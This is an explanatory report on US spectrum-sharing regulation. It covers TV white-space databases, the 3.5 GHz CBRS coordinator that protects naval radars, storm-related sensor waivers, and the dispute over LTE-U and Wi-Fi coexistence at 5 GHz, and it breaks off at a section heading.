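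Marcus Spectrum's *2 Pragmatic Cognitive Radio Papers from DySPAN 2010*, by a former FCC engineer, explains that the more certain a regulator wants to be that no interference will occur, the less of the idle spectrum anyone can use. It also argues that opponents exaggerate sensing errors, since more sensitive detectors and measurements from several places can make them as rare as one likes. That may be true of missed detections, but greater sensitivity also prevents more radios from transmitting when they would have caused no interference.

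### Why the FCC dropped sensing

The 2008 rules avoided most of this waste by relying little on sensing to protect television. A device had to check its channel at least once a minute. If it detected a television signal on a channel that the database listed as free, it only had to inform its operator, who could choose another channel. The FCC reasoned that a device can pick up a station from well outside the station's coverage area. The rules were stricter for microphones, requiring a device that detected one to leave the channel within two seconds.

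Other devices in the same network had to leave the channel too. Shure, a microphone manufacturer, defended this rule because a network is more likely than a single device to detect a hidden microphone. An association of wireless internet providers objected that one detection could shut down an entire network. Pooling measurements does make false alarms more likely. If 100 devices each have an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 63%.

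Seventeen parties asked the FCC to reconsider the rules, and in 2010 it stopped requiring sensing in devices that used the database. The FCC argued that the database had always been the main protection for television. Sensors could not distinguish licensed microphones from unlicensed ones, which the FCC believed were far more numerous. It argued that sensing would therefore give priority to thousands of users who had no right to it. Manufacturers had also complained about false alarms and the cost of developing the sensors.

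The FCC still allowed devices that rely on sensing alone, at no more than 50 milliwatts. Their makers would have to submit a prototype and show in public laboratory and field tests that it did not interfere.

Broadcasters had never thought sensing was enough. In their reply to the petitions, two broadcasting associations, MSTV and NAB, pointed to "the failure of sensing" to keep devices off occupied channels and opposed quickly introducing devices that relied on it alone. But many in the industry wanted sensing as a second safeguard. CommLawCenter called it the "safety valve" of the original plan and argued that a system without a backup is bound to be less reliable. It warned that, because of the terrain, some viewers in Fresno, California, receive stations well beyond their predicted coverage, on channels that a database would treat as free.

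This argument is stronger for microphones than for television. Under the 2008 rules, a device that detected a television signal could carry on transmitting, so when the FCC stopped requiring sensing, it removed only a warning. The warning could still have been useful, because if many devices in Fresno detected a strong station on a channel the database listed as free, the database was probably wrong. Adaptrum had asked the FCC to let administrators use such measurements to improve their coverage predictions. The FCC replied that, without compulsory sensing, the measurements would not be available.

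### How the database works

The database starts with the FCC's licence records. For each television station, it calculates a service contour, the boundary within which the FCC protects reception. For a digital station, the contour marks where standard curves predict an adequate signal at half of all locations 90% of the time. The database adds a safety distance, which is greater for devices with higher antennas, and sends the device a list of the channels it may use. Adaptrum objected that the curves dated from 1966 and asked for a more accurate model. The FCC kept the curves because nobody had described a better model.

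Licence records don't cover every protected user. Cable companies can register antennas that receive distant stations, and event organisers can register where and when they use licensed microphones. The FCC also set a protection zone around a radio telescope near Socorro, New Mexico, which sensing could not have protected.

A device must determine its location to within 50 metres. The FCC first proposed 10 metres, but manufacturers pointed out that television signals hardly change over such distances. Fixed devices, which may radiate up to 4 watts, must also register their owner and location. Portable devices may radiate up to 100 milliwatts. Some find their own location, and they must check it every 60 seconds and query the database again if they have moved. Simpler ones get their channel list from a device that can query the database, and must confirm at least once a minute that they are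 still within that device's range.

Even a device that stays in one place must query the database every day. If it cannot reach the database, it must stop transmitting by the end of the following day, which is a version of Peha's rule for out-of-date registers. To cover this period, the database sends a schedule along with the list of available channels. If a theatre has booked a channel from three in the afternoon, the schedule sent to a device at nine that morning includes the time when it must stop using that channel.

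Shure wanted devices to check the database at least hourly and to stop after four hours without contact. MSTV and NAB also asked for hourly checks. Wi-Fi manufacturers suggested that the database could instead send changes to the affected devices almost at once. The FCC kept the daily check because television stations rarely change channel and organisers usually know about events more than a day ahead. It said more frequent checks would add a lot of traffic for little benefit.

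The FCC tightened security by requiring devices to accept channel lists only from administrators it has approved, over a protected connection. The database must also refuse any device whose identification number does not belong to a certified model. TV Technology's *White Space Rules Show FCC Interference Fears* adds that, at the FCC's request, the database must be able to tell a particular device, or every device of one model, that no channels are available. This works only on devices that obey the database, but if the 5 GHz devices in San Juan had needed a database's permission to transmit, the FCC could have stopped a faulty model everywhere within about two days without finding a single unit.

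Private companies run the databases. The FCC's *Unlicensed Operation in the TV Broadcast Bands* (2011) conditionally appointed nine administrators, including Google, and required a public trial of at least 45 days for each database so that outsiders could look for errors. A rival applicant had objected that Google might also make devices and would see data about its competitors' products. In response, the FCC forbade all administrators to use the data against competitors. According to the FCC's *Third Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2012), Microsoft later became the tenth administrator, but by April 2012 only Spectrum Bridge had approval to serve devices.

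### Users outside the register and false records within it

Wireless microphones are the clearest example of how a database protects only those who can register. If a theatre registers its licensed microphones, white-space devices must keep a distance of up to a kilometre while the theatre is using the channel. A licensed news crew covering a fire cannot register in advance, so the FCC reserved two channels nationwide for such crews and barred white-space devices from transmitting on them. In a city with only two vacant channels, this left no channels for white-space devices.

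Most unlicensed microphones are protected only on those two channels and any others that the devices cannot use. The FCC made an exception for large venues, which may register if they have more microphones than the available channels can hold. A small church with three unlicensed microphones cannot register and has to accept interference on any other channel. Its congregation suffers the same loss as a licensed theatre's audience would, but the FCC decided that the church had no claim to priority.

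A database therefore works well for users who are known, registered and slow to change, including those that transmit nothing. It misses people who cannot register, do not know they should, or move before the next check. It also misses viewers whose reception is better than the curves predict. Sensing could in principle have detected an unregistered microphone, but the prototypes could not do so reliably.

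The database also depends on accurate information about the devices. The 2012 rules let a professional installer enter a fixed device's location instead of requiring the device to determine it. If the entry is wrong, the database returns the free channels for a different place, and investigators tracing interference will go to the wrong location. In 2015 the National Association of Broadcasters told the FCC that many records of fixed devices were plainly false, with invented owners and wrong locations. In 2019 the FCC abolished the installer option and required fixed devices to determine their own location. This removed the easiest way to record a false location, but a record can still contain a false owner's name.

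### The same idea at 6 GHz

In 2020 the FCC used a similar design to open the 6 GHz band to Wi-Fi. The main primary users there are fixed microwave links, which carry data between towers for telephone companies, utilities and emergency services. These links suit a register well because they are licensed, stay in one place and seldom change.

A Wi-Fi access point that transmits at standard power must report its location to an automated frequency coordination system. The system uses the licence records to calculate which frequencies the access point may use and how much power is safe on each. The access point must also report how uncertain its location is, so the system can protect the links wherever the access point might be. As with white spaces, the access point must check again every day. The FCC approved the first of these systems for commercial use in February 2024.

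Low-power indoor access points may use the band without consulting the system. The FCC relies on their power limit and the walls around them to protect the microwave links, so these access points don't need a sensor or an accurate record of who is nearby.

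## Naval radar and the 3.5 GHz coordinator: permission that can be withdrawn

A register of fixed users cannot protect warships, because they move and the Navy does not publish where they are. Navy radars use frequencies around 3.5 GHz, and permanently keeping commercial transmitters out of range of every possible ship would have closed much of the band to commercial use in places where many Americans live. Coastal watershed counties hold 52% of the US population, according to *Spectrum Sharing at 3.5 GHz*, by Caromi, Hale and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory.

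In 2015 the FCC opened the frequencies from 3550 to 3700 MHz to commercial users as the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS). Sensors on the coast detect naval radars. An automated coordinator, the spectrum access system (SAS), gives each base station permission to transmit and withdraws it when a ship needs the channel. Full commercial service began in 2020, and by 2026 the band had 433,000 devices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponent Studies*.

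### Three tiers of users

The federal rules for the band, *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (eCFR, 2026), rank users in three tiers. Military radars and certain satellite ground stations are the primary users and form the top tier. Below them are companies that bought priority access licences at auction. Each licence covers a 10 MHz channel in one county for ten years. A county can have at most seven licences, and one company can hold up to four.

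The lowest tier, general authorised access, needs no individual licence. Its users may transmit on any channel the higher tiers are not using. They must accept interference from both higher tiers and have no protection from one another. In July 2026 they operated 96.3% of the radios in the band (Neenan, 2026, *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says*).

The SAS protects the buyer of a priority licence only around base stations that are in use. It stops counting a station as in use after seven days without contact, and other users can then have the channel.

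### From a ship's radar to a silent base station

Engineers have divided the coastal waters into dynamic protection areas. Each area has a neighbourhood on land where base stations might interfere with a radar in the area. While an area is inactive, base stations on shore may use all its channels.

Suppose an aircraft carrier approaches Norfolk, Virginia, with its radar on. A coastal sensor detects the signal, and the sensor network reports the channel and the protection area to the SAS. The SAS activates the area and looks up a precomputed "move list" of the base stations that would together cause too much interference on that channel. It tries to move each of these stations to another channel and suspends those it cannot move.

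A base station has 60 seconds to stop transmitting, change channel or reduce its power when instructed. The phones and home receivers connected to it may transmit only while they can decode its authorisation signal, and they must follow the station's instructions within 10 seconds. The SAS must confirm within 300 seconds of the sensor network's report that every affected station has changed channel or stopped transmitting.

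Five minutes is long compared with the 10 seconds Wi-Fi devices have to leave a weather radar's channel. A ship at 30 knots covers less than 5 km in that time, so the delay matters little if the sensor detects its radar far enough out to sea. A ship that first switches on its radar close to shore could suffer interference for the full five minutes, plus the time the sensor takes to recognise the signal.

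Separate sensors avoid several faults that engineers found in San Juan. They do not have to listen in the gaps between their own transmissions, and an internet provider cannot disable them by setting the country to "Brazil" in a menu. Planners can also place them where they have a good view of the sea. In simulations, Caromi and colleagues found that one antenna could cover each coastal protection area, usually from a height of 100 metres. But such an antenna also picks up radars in neighbouring areas and further out at sea, which cause false alarms. The planners therefore had to choose sites and antennas that covered the whole area and as little as possible beyond it.

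The radar remains difficult to detect because strong emissions from radars in the neighbouring band can bury its signal. NIST recorded two months of signals at each of two naval bases, in San Diego and Norfolk, and compared 13 methods of detecting one type of shipborne radar in the recordings. A small neural network offered the best balance between accuracy and computation. Its results suggest that the radar occupied its channel about 29% of the time, with a median period of use of 20 minutes and a median gap of 70 minutes. A permanent exclusion zone would have left the channel idle during those gaps.

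### Heartbeats

A base station whose internet connection has failed cannot receive an instruction to stop. Permission to transmit therefore expires unless the station renews it through a regular exchange of messages called a heartbeat. Each reply from the SAS includes the time at which the station must stop if it receives no further reply.

Google Cloud's *SAS* gives the intervals that Google's coordinator uses for stations in coastal protection areas. A station checks in every 60 seconds, and each reply allows it to transmit for four minutes. Suppose a station renews its permission at noon, its connection fails a few seconds later, and a sensor then detects a radar. The station receives no warning, but its permission runs out at 12:04. Even if it then takes the full 60 seconds to stop, it meets the 300-second limit.

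With the television database, a device that loses contact can keep transmitting until the end of the next day. A heartbeat shortens that delay, so the same approach can protect a bystander that arrives without notice. It still works only if the radio follows instructions, so the rules require manufacturers to secure the software against modification and the SAS to refuse service to uncertified devices.

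The short interval also means that a brief internet fault can stop a working base station from transmitting, even if it is hundreds of kilometres from any radar. In September 2023, NTIA (2023) told the FCC that coordinators could extend the period from 300 seconds to 24 hours for some stations. According to RCR Wireless, stations outside the neighbourhoods qualify on any channel, and stations inside them qualify if they use the top 50 MHz of the band. The others still have to renew within 300 seconds. Google chose to extend its period only to six hours, with a check every 30 minutes.

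### Calculating who has to move

The move list keeps total interference within a limit that the Defense Department set. At any point in a coastal protection area, a radar antenna may receive no more than −144 dBm of interference in a 10 MHz channel, which is 40 dB below the natural noise in that channel. The limit is so low partly because it applies before the radar's dish concentrates the signal.

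For many points in the protection area, the SAS estimates how much of each station's signal would reach a radar there. It uses the station's registered location, antenna height and power, and a model of the terrain in between. If the combined signal is too high, the SAS puts the strongest contributors on the move list until the total from the remaining stations is within the limit.

Suppose five stations would deliver 60%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the permitted interference, for a total of 125%. Removing the first brings the total down to 65%, so the other four can stay. The calculation has to consider every direction the radar might point, since its antenna picks up much more from the direction it faces.

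Signals also travel further on some days than on others. In the original method, the SAS drew 2,000 random values for the loss on each path and required total interference to stay within the limit in 95% of cases. Caromi and colleagues ran this calculation for 80,000 simulated stations around New York. They also ran it 100 times for 22,000 stations around San Diego to see how much the random draws alone changed the result, and found that a margin of 1.5 dB was enough to cover this variation. NTIA used NIST's software as the reference when it tested commercial coordinators for certification.

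No SAS can make this calculation alone, because several companies run competing systems and a radar receives signals from all their customers. The rules require the companies to share the necessary records.

### The cap that had no coordinator

The FCC had tried to cap total interference before. In November 2003 it proposed a measure called interference temperature, which expresses the unwanted power reaching a receiver's antenna as the temperature that would produce the same amount of natural noise:

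T = P / (kB)

Here P is the unwanted power in watts, B is the bandwidth in hertz and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. If a receiver's surroundings produce noise at 290 kelvin and the FCC sets a cap of 400 kelvin, newcomers can add a total of 110 kelvin. In a 10 MHz channel, that is about −108 dBm. Newcomers could use any room below the cap without finding an empty channel.

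The hidden node problem arose again because a device can measure the interference temperature at its own antenna but not at the receiver it is supposed to protect. The FCC suggested that monitoring stations could measure the level and broadcast it. But if all the devices responded to the same reading at once, together they could exceed the cap, so someone would still have had to divide the remaining room among an unknown number of devices. Mobile carriers also objected that any added noise would reduce the capacity of networks they had paid for.

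The FCC closed the proceeding by order in May 2007, noting that commenters generally thought the approach unworkable and likely to increase interference, and that nobody had supplied specific technical rules to implement it. The record had also become outdated.

The 3.5 GHz band has a cap on interference at the receiver, much like the one proposed in 2003. The cap is workable because the SAS has a record of every base station and can order particular ones to stop. However, the SAS calculates the total interference instead of measuring it, so the protection depends on accurate registrations and a good model of how signals travel.

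### When a sensor fails

If a sensor cannot determine whether a radar is present, the sensor network must activate the protection area automatically. The SAS then treats the area as occupied, and the affected base stations change channels or stop transmitting. A Wi-Fi access point with a broken radar detector, by contrast, keeps transmitting as if there were no radar. Under the 3.5 GHz rule, a faulty sensor disrupts commercial users, which gives the companies that run the sensors a reason to maintain them.

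The default can disrupt service during a storm. Federated Wireless, which runs a sensor network and the largest SAS, asked the FCC to suspend the default in seven protection areas on 21 July 2026, when Tropical Storm Bertha was about to reach the Gulf coast. It warned that power cuts could disable the sensors and thereby activate the areas, affecting about 60,000 base stations and potentially disconnecting millions of customers. Some of these customers would need their connections to follow news of the storm or to restore water and electricity.

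The FCC agreed two days later. The FCC's *Federated Wireless, Inc. Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver* (2026) allowed Federated to treat the areas as inactive, on five conditions:

1. The waiver applies only while a power cut or a failed data link prevents the sensors from communicating with Federated's SAS.
2. It ends on 6 August 2026, or earlier if power and the data link return.
3. Federated must confirm to the FCC, the Department of War and the Navy that service is back, within three business days.
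4. Any request for more time must explain what Federated has done to reactivate the sensors and what remains to be done, and must arrive at least three business days before the waiver expires.
5. The sensor operator must activate the areas immediately if the FCC, NTIA or the Department of War tells it to.

The figure of 60,000 is Federated's own, and those stations might not all have stopped transmitting. The coastal protection areas cover only the lower 100 MHz of the band, so some stations could have moved to the top 50 MHz, although it might soon have become crowded.

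For up to two weeks, the waiver reversed the default. If a ship entered one of the areas while the area's sensor was down, base stations could keep transmitting until an official intervened. The Navy would have to ask for protection it normally gets automatically, and asking would reveal that it was using the band there. The risk was probably small during the storm, when few ships would stay close to shore, but it could be larger during the days of repairs afterwards.

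The FCC cites 16 earlier waivers as examples: three in 2022, starting in September, two in 2023, eight in 2024 and three in the first months of 2026. The FCC (2023) granted one of them after Typhoon Mawar, for protection areas around Guam. Seventeen waivers in under four years are too many to count as rare exceptions. Storms on these coasts are predictable, and backup power or a second data link might keep more of the sensors running. None of the five conditions requires either, and an operator that expects another waiver has less reason to pay for them.

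### Starting strict and loosening

The military began with cautious assumptions at 3.5 GHz and has since relaxed them, whereas regulators at 5 GHz started with a weak test and had to tighten it. NTIA's *Promoting Investment in the 3550-3700 MHz Band* (June 2024) set out three changes to the interference calculation, and the FCC approved them that July.

The original calculation assumed that every base station transmitted constantly at full load. The new one assumes that each station transmits 80% of the time, because it needs gaps to receive, and that the network carries 20% of its maximum traffic. Together, these assumptions reduce the power counted for each station to 16% of its original value, a drop of 8 dB, so a 50-watt station now counts as 8 watts.

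The second change replaces the 2,000 random draws with the median loss on each path. The third accounts for buildings and trees around stations that are at least 250 metres from the protection area and have antennas no more than 6 metres above the ground.

The neighbourhoods could then shrink. *NASCTN CBRS Sharing Ecosystem Assessment* (McGillivray, Nguyen and Schumann, 2024) shows the neighbourhood for high-power stations near Norfolk shrinking from 368 km to 80 km. NTIA expected the number of people living outside the neighbourhoods to rise from 168 million to 240 million. New America, a think tank that supports sharing, says in its *CBRS 2.0 FAQ* that for low-power stations with low antennas, the population in areas subject to periodic interruptions would fall from about 55 million to under 10 million.

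These assumptions are more realistic on average, but they leave less protection in unusual conditions. If the networks around a harbour reach 60% of their maximum traffic on a busy evening, they emit three times as much as the calculation assumes. A median is too optimistic about half the time on any one path, although errors on many independent paths partly cancel out. NTIA justified the changes by citing "higher confidence through experience". The Defense Department took part in the discussions. Base stations outside the smaller neighbourhoods still have a legal duty not to cause harmful interference.

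The experience at 3.5 GHz was encouraging. Hill (2024), in *Expanded ‘CBRS 2.0’ access expected by late this summer*, quotes an NTIA official, Sarah Morris, as saying that nobody had reported harmful interference to naval systems. About 370,000 base stations were active by the end of 2023. At 5 GHz, by contrast, interference with weather radars was serious enough to prompt an investigation less than three years after the first device was certified. But the lack of reports is weaker evidence than measurements, since a radar can lose sensitivity without its operators noticing, and the Navy might not publicise a problem with its radars.

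### Measuring whether it works

The Defense Department asked for independent measurements. The National Advanced Spectrum and Communications Test Network, a group of federal agencies with its office at NIST, is making them. It aims to find out how quickly base stations respond when a protection area becomes active, how much they emit near the coast, and whether the background level rises as companies install more base stations. By September 2024 it had six sensors operating, including one at Hampton University near Norfolk and another on the USS Midway, a museum ship in San Diego. A sensor in Boulder, Colorado, far from any coast, provides a baseline.

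The instruments are not sensitive enough to check directly whether signals stay within the limit that protects the radars. Their own noise is about −98 dBm in a 10 MHz channel, 46 dB above the limit, and their antennas make up only 9 to 20 dB of the difference. They can measure stronger signals near the shore, but the engineers need a model to estimate how strong the signals are when they reach a ship.

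McGillivray and colleagues list several reasons to distrust such a model. The registration data they receive from industry have been deliberately blurred, so the location, height and power of each station may be wrong. They do not know which stations are transmitting at any moment or at what power. One nearby station can dominate a reading, and different companies' coordinators may not apply the reference method the same way. The calculated level is also a standard for protection rather than a prediction of what an instrument would measure.

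The coordinators were due to adopt the 2024 relaxations while the group was still installing sensors. In January 2026 the group published the *CBRS Sharing Ecosystem Assessment (SEA) Sensor Data Manual* (Sanders, Romaniello and colleagues, 2026), which describes the sites, signal processing and software for outside researchers. The manual makes the system easier to check, but it does not assess whether the radars are adequately protected.

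### Protecting a user that wants to stay hidden

The sensors let the Navy get protection without announcing its movements. Private companies run them, and neither the sensors nor the SAS may keep or disclose information about a military system's movement or position beyond what they need to operate. The rules also prohibited any connection to sensitive military databases. Records of military transmissions follow separate retention policies, while an SAS must keep its other records for at least five years.

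Some information still leaks, because nearby base stations lose a particular channel when a protection area becomes active, and their owners can guess why. NIST researchers have published studies of how an attacker could infer a military user's frequency from a sharing system's behaviour. False alarms make such guesses less reliable, but they also interrupt commercial service.

At some sites the military has given up some secrecy in return for more certainty. It reserves frequencies for tests and training through an online calendar, and the SAS activates the protection area for the reserved period. Because the Defense Department manages the calendar, the FCC (2023) had to waive its ban on connections to military systems. The Navy also used the calendar around Hawaii so that commercial service could start there before sensors were in place (FCC, 2023).

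Using a reservation avoids the risk of mistaking one radar for another, and it still works if a storm knocks out a coastal mast. But someone has to enter it correctly, and it reveals an operation to outsiders in advance. The FCC's *Promoting Investment in the 3550–3700 MHz Band* (2024) asked whether to extend the calendar to other areas, particularly Alaska and Hawaii. Eleven ground-based radars have a simpler arrangement. Their protection areas are always active, so the SAS limits interference continuously and nobody has to detect or announce radar activity.

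At the 2024 event that Hill reported, Elvira Pearce, a Navy spectrum official, was open to sharing but did not assume this design would suit other bands. She said those bands contain different systems and any new framework should be more flexible. Jennifer McCarthy of Federated called the military's early caution reasonable for something new and wanted regular reviews to loosen the rules further. Federated sells access to the band, so it gains when fewer base stations have to stop.

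### Disputes over power and certainty

The coordinators may charge commercial users a reasonable fee, but the Navy pays nothing for the protection of its radars. Mobile carriers, however, complain mainly about the limits on how they can use the band. High-power base stations may radiate up to 50 watts per 10 MHz, which the carriers consider too little for wide mobile coverage. Verizon spent nearly $2 billion on priority licences in 2020 and has proposed a new class of stations with much higher power. AT&T also supports higher power and has suggested moving the existing users elsewhere and auctioning the band to carriers.

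Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power* (2026) reports the objections of Andy Clegg, a former Google engineer who helped design the system. He said stronger transmitters would interfere with users on neighbouring channels, and that the coordinators "have no way of dealing with this" because neither the rules nor the standards cover it. Higher power would also enlarge the areas where free users must give way to radars and priority licensees. In the SAS's calculation, a station that transmits 10 dB more power counts as ten stations at the old power.

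Two senators, Lujan and Fischer (2026), urged the FCC to leave the power limits alone. They argued that the present rules support rural internet providers, factories, tribal networks and military bases that run their own networks in the band. The military is thus both the bystander and one of the newcomers. Arpan Sura, an adviser to the FCC's chairman, has questioned whether the number of devices is a good measure of use of the band, and has asked for a quantitative definition of success.

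Another criticism is that a company cannot build a dependable service on permission it may lose in five minutes. *Sharing Without Daring* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, proposes auctioning "super-priority" rights to commercial users who need reliable access at full power. They could then buy certainty within a shared band instead of demanding exclusive licences. But guaranteeing access for one user means reducing it for another, and the Navy can give up little because its radars must be able to operate at short notice.

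The coordinators are also a source of uncertainty. Google stopped accepting new customers for its SAS in June 2026, and Google Cloud's *Spectrum Access System (SAS) retirement* tells existing customers to move to another provider before the service shuts down on 10 June 2027. Google promises to keep its coastal sensors running only until then. *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports that Federated already had about 85% of the market in June 2026. Nokia, Sony and other approved providers remain, but a fault at Federated would now affect most of the band.

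Federated has warned that a rush of late requests could interrupt service to homes, factories and private networks. It stands to gain customers from the warning, but the risk does follow from how the heartbeat works. A base station that still depends on Google's SAS when the SAS closes will get no more heartbeat replies, and its permission to transmit will expire within hours, even if no ship is nearby.

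## Wi-Fi and LTE in unlicensed bands: etiquette among equals

Unlicensed devices have no priority over one another, unlike weather radars, television stations and warships, which have priority over newcomers in their bands. CommLawBlog's *Wi-Fi Holds Its Breath as FCC OKs LTE-U* (2017) explains that the FCC does not consider how well unlicensed devices coexist when it certifies them. They avoid interfering with each other mainly through listen-before-talk, the etiquette of checking that a channel is quiet before transmitting. Between 2014 and 2017, mobile carriers moved to bring LTE, the 4G phone standard, into Wi-Fi's 5 GHz band, and the mobile and Wi-Fi industries fought over how an LTE base station should behave there.

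### Two devices taking turns

The timings below are for ordinary data on Wi-Fi, as listed by Sathya, Rochman and Ghosh (2021), in *Hidden-nodes in coexisting LAA & Wi-Fi*.

1. The device checks that the channel has been quiet for 27 microseconds.
2. It draws a random number from 0 to 15 and counts down by one for every 9 microseconds of quiet, pausing whenever the channel is busy.
3. At zero it transmits, for at most about 2.5 milliseconds.
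4. If no acknowledgement arrives, it assumes a collision, doubles the range of numbers and starts again. After repeated failures the wait can reach 9.2 milliseconds. A success resets the range.

Suppose devices A and B are both waiting for a third to finish. A draws 4 and B draws 9. A reaches zero first and transmits, while B pauses with 5 left. After transmitting, A draws 12 for its next packet, so B reaches zero first and transmits. The two have shared the channel without exchanging a message.

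If both had drawn 4, they would have started together and spoilt both packets. With 16 numbers to draw from, the chance of a tie is 1 in 16, and after the doubling, 1 in 32. Ties are more frequent on a crowded channel, so devices wait longer on average, although none of them has a count of the others.

### The etiquette of the 1990s

In 1993 the FCC wrote a procedure of this kind into its rules for unlicensed personal communications services, a category meant for cordless phones and portable computers. Section 15.321, the version for data devices, covered 1910–1920 MHz and 2390–2400 MHz. It required a device to listen for 50 microseconds before transmitting for up to 10 milliseconds. The device then had to wait a random time of up to 750 microseconds before trying again, and each failed attempt doubled that limit, up to 12 milliseconds. The weaker a device's transmitter, the stronger the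 signals it could ignore. Engineers later used much the same reasoning to set radar-detection thresholds.

Voice devices cannot compete for the channel every 10 milliseconds during a call, so they were given a different rule. eCFR's *Unlicensed Personal Communications Service Devices* shows that the rule was still in force in July 2026, at 1920–1930 MHz. A device typically listens for 10 milliseconds and may then hold its channel for up to eight hours, provided the device at the other end acknowledges it at least every 30 seconds. If every channel is busy, a device that monitors at least 20 of them may use the quietest.

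Until 2012, it could do so only if the signal on that channel was below a ceiling. The FCC's *Unlicensed Personal Communications Service Devices in the 1920–1930 MHz Band* (2012) removed the ceiling on the grounds that these devices are so weak that two would have to be less than a foot apart to affect each other. All eight commenters supported the proposals.

That is a good record, but cordless phones are an easy case because they use little power and mostly follow one standard. The data rule was hardly tested. A guide published by the Organization of American States found no sign that anyone had developed data devices for 1910–1920 MHz. Manufacturers had gone to 2.4 and 5 GHz, where there was more spectrum.

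### Why a considerate device loses

A company that wastes its own licensed spectrum suffers the loss itself, whereas waste in a shared band mostly harms the neighbours. *The Path Towards Efficient Coexistence in Unlicensed Spectrum* (Peha, 2000) gives the example of citizens' band radio. When the band became crowded, many users bought more powerful transmitters, which made the interference worse and led others to do the same.

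A device that listens before transmitting can still benefit from holding the channel when it has nothing to send. Suppose it has sent all its data but expects more in 3 milliseconds. If it stops, it will have to wait again, and a neighbour may take the channel for 10 milliseconds. If it fills the time with padding, it keeps the channel and the neighbour waits instead. The current rule for voice devices requires them to stop when they have nothing to send, with an exception for control signals.

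Peha used game theory to show that under some conditions a device bound by the 1990s etiquette does better by transmitting for longer than it needs to. Its neighbour's best response is to be much greedier, and the escalation can severely degrade service for both. A cap on the length of each transmission limits this escalation, though every device may end up at the cap. Peha proposed giving devices that hog the channel a lower power limit or a stricter test of whether the channel is free, in addition to longer silences.

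Peha also warned in 2000 that the rules would become harder to change every year as more devices came into use. The FCC asked in 2003 whether its main unlicensed bands should have an etiquette, dropped the idea in 2004 after opposition, and later rejected it again, according to Benton's *FCC Rejects an Unlicensed Spectrum Etiquette*. An FCC working paper, *Enhancing Spectrum's Value Market-Informed Congestion Etiquettes*, suggests that these decisions may have left the bands less efficient than they could have been. In its experiments, the etiquette that most unlicensed equipment uses was 42% efficient on average, while one that used information about users reached 70%, though real bands may differ.

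The FCC made exceptions at 3650–3700 MHz and, in 2020, for low-power indoor devices at 6 GHz, where it required some form of contention protocol. But at 5 GHz in the United States, Wi-Fi's listening procedure was an industry standard and not a legal duty, much like the voluntary rules websites publish for crawlers. A company with a different technology could lawfully ignore it.

### LTE-U and licensed-assisted access

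Teng, Guo and Honig (2014) reported that major standards bodies were considering whether to adapt LTE for unlicensed bands. Carriers wanted to move traffic from frequencies they had bought at auction to free ones. Two versions of unlicensed LTE emerged.

Ericsson, Qualcomm, Samsung, Verizon and Alcatel-Lucent developed LTE-U outside the usual standards body. According to *An Experimental Evaluation of LTE-U/Wi-Fi Coexistence*, by Jindal, Breslin and Norman, the companies designed it for countries that do not require listen-before-talk. An LTE-U base station transmits for part of a repeating cycle and is silent for the rest. *LtFi* (2017) reports that Qualcomm recommended cycles of 40, 80 or 160 milliseconds, with the transmitter on for at most half the time. The station estimates how busy the channel is and adjusts the split itself.

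When LTE-U transmitted half the time, Wi-Fi kept less than half its throughput. LTE-U starts on schedule, even if a Wi-Fi device is in the middle of a packet. The packet is lost, and the Wi-Fi device treats the loss as a collision and doubles its waiting range. RCR Wireless' *LTE-U testing* reports that Google's engineers identified these interrupted packets as one of two main problems. In a test by CableLabs, the cable industry's laboratory, Wi-Fi kept half its throughput only if LTE-U was on for no more than 35% of the time (Hill, in *LTE-U update*). Google and the cable companies had a stake in Wi-Fi, while Qualcomm, which ran simulations in which Wi-Fi lost nothing, had a stake in LTE-U.

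CableLabs also complained that the LTE-U specification required a station to be able to switch on and off when it sensed other operators, but not to share time fairly. *Analysis of CSAT performance in Wi-Fi and LTE-U Coexistence* (Sathya, Mehrnoush and colleagues, 2018) reports that on a channel that seemed vacant, the station could transmit for 20 milliseconds and pause for one, which is 95% of the time. This makes it hard for a new Wi-Fi access point to get started, because it has to broadcast short beacons before phones can find it. A device that adapts only to the neighbours it detects can therefore keep new ones from becoming detectable. *Evolution of Small Cell from 4G to 6G* (2021) describes experiments in which high duty cycles disrupted Wi-Fi beacons, and recommends that LTE-U leave longer gaps even when no Wi-Fi is present.

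Licensed-assisted access (LAA), which the mobile industry's standards body completed in 2016, listens for other transmissions before sending its own. The procedure resembles Wi-Fi's, but Sathya, Rochman and Ghosh list several differences in the settings for ordinary data.

| | Wi-Fi | LAA |
|---|---|---|
| Longest transmission | 2.5 ms | 8 ms, or 10 ms if no Wi-Fi is present |
| Largest waiting range | 9.2 ms | 0.63 ms |
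| What makes the range double | one failed transmission | failure reports for 80% of the data |
| Signal level at which the device defers | −82 dBm for Wi-Fi, −62 dBm for anything else | −72 dBm |

LAA initially waits slightly longer than Wi-Fi, checking that the channel is idle for 43 microseconds before it transmits. But if the two alternated transmissions of maximum length, LAA would occupy the channel for about 76% of the transmission time. After repeated collisions, Wi-Fi would also back off much further than LAA.

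### A test plan that neither side liked

In January 2016 the FCC let Qualcomm run very small trials of LTE-U at Verizon sites in Oklahoma City and Raleigh. It left the Wi-Fi and cellular industries to settle how to test for coexistence. The Wi-Fi Alliance, the trade group that certifies Wi-Fi products, published a test plan that September after months of argument.

The main disputes were over how complex the tests should be and how faint a Wi-Fi signal LTE-U should have to protect. RCR Wireless' *Wi-Fi Alliance completes LTE-U/Wi-Fi coexistence plan* reports that the plan included tests at three signal levels, the faintest at −82 dBm. The Alliance admitted that "consensus was unachievable" on some points, which it decided itself. It did not ask the FCC to make the plan compulsory.

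LTE-U's supporters objected that the plan would make LTE-U protect Wi-Fi "100-times more" than Wi-Fi protected LTE-U (RCR Wireless). The figure presumably comes from Wi-Fi's two thresholds. A Wi-Fi device defers to other Wi-Fi signals at −82 dBm but to all other signals only at −62 dBm, which is 100 times as strong. Consumer advocates thought the plan was too weak. New America's *WiFu Statement on Wi-Fi Alliance LTE-U Coexistence Test Plan* warned that the compromises could leave half of Wi-Fi connections at risk of disruption.

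The FCC certified the first LTE-U devices in February 2017. They had passed the industry's tests, but the FCC repeated that it did not require those tests. It had already certified LAA devices under its ordinary rules. LTE-U did not spread much. By 2021, according to *Evolution of Small Cell from 4G to 6G*, the industry was no longer considering it for wide deployment, and carriers were installing LAA.

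### What happened to Wi-Fi next to LAA

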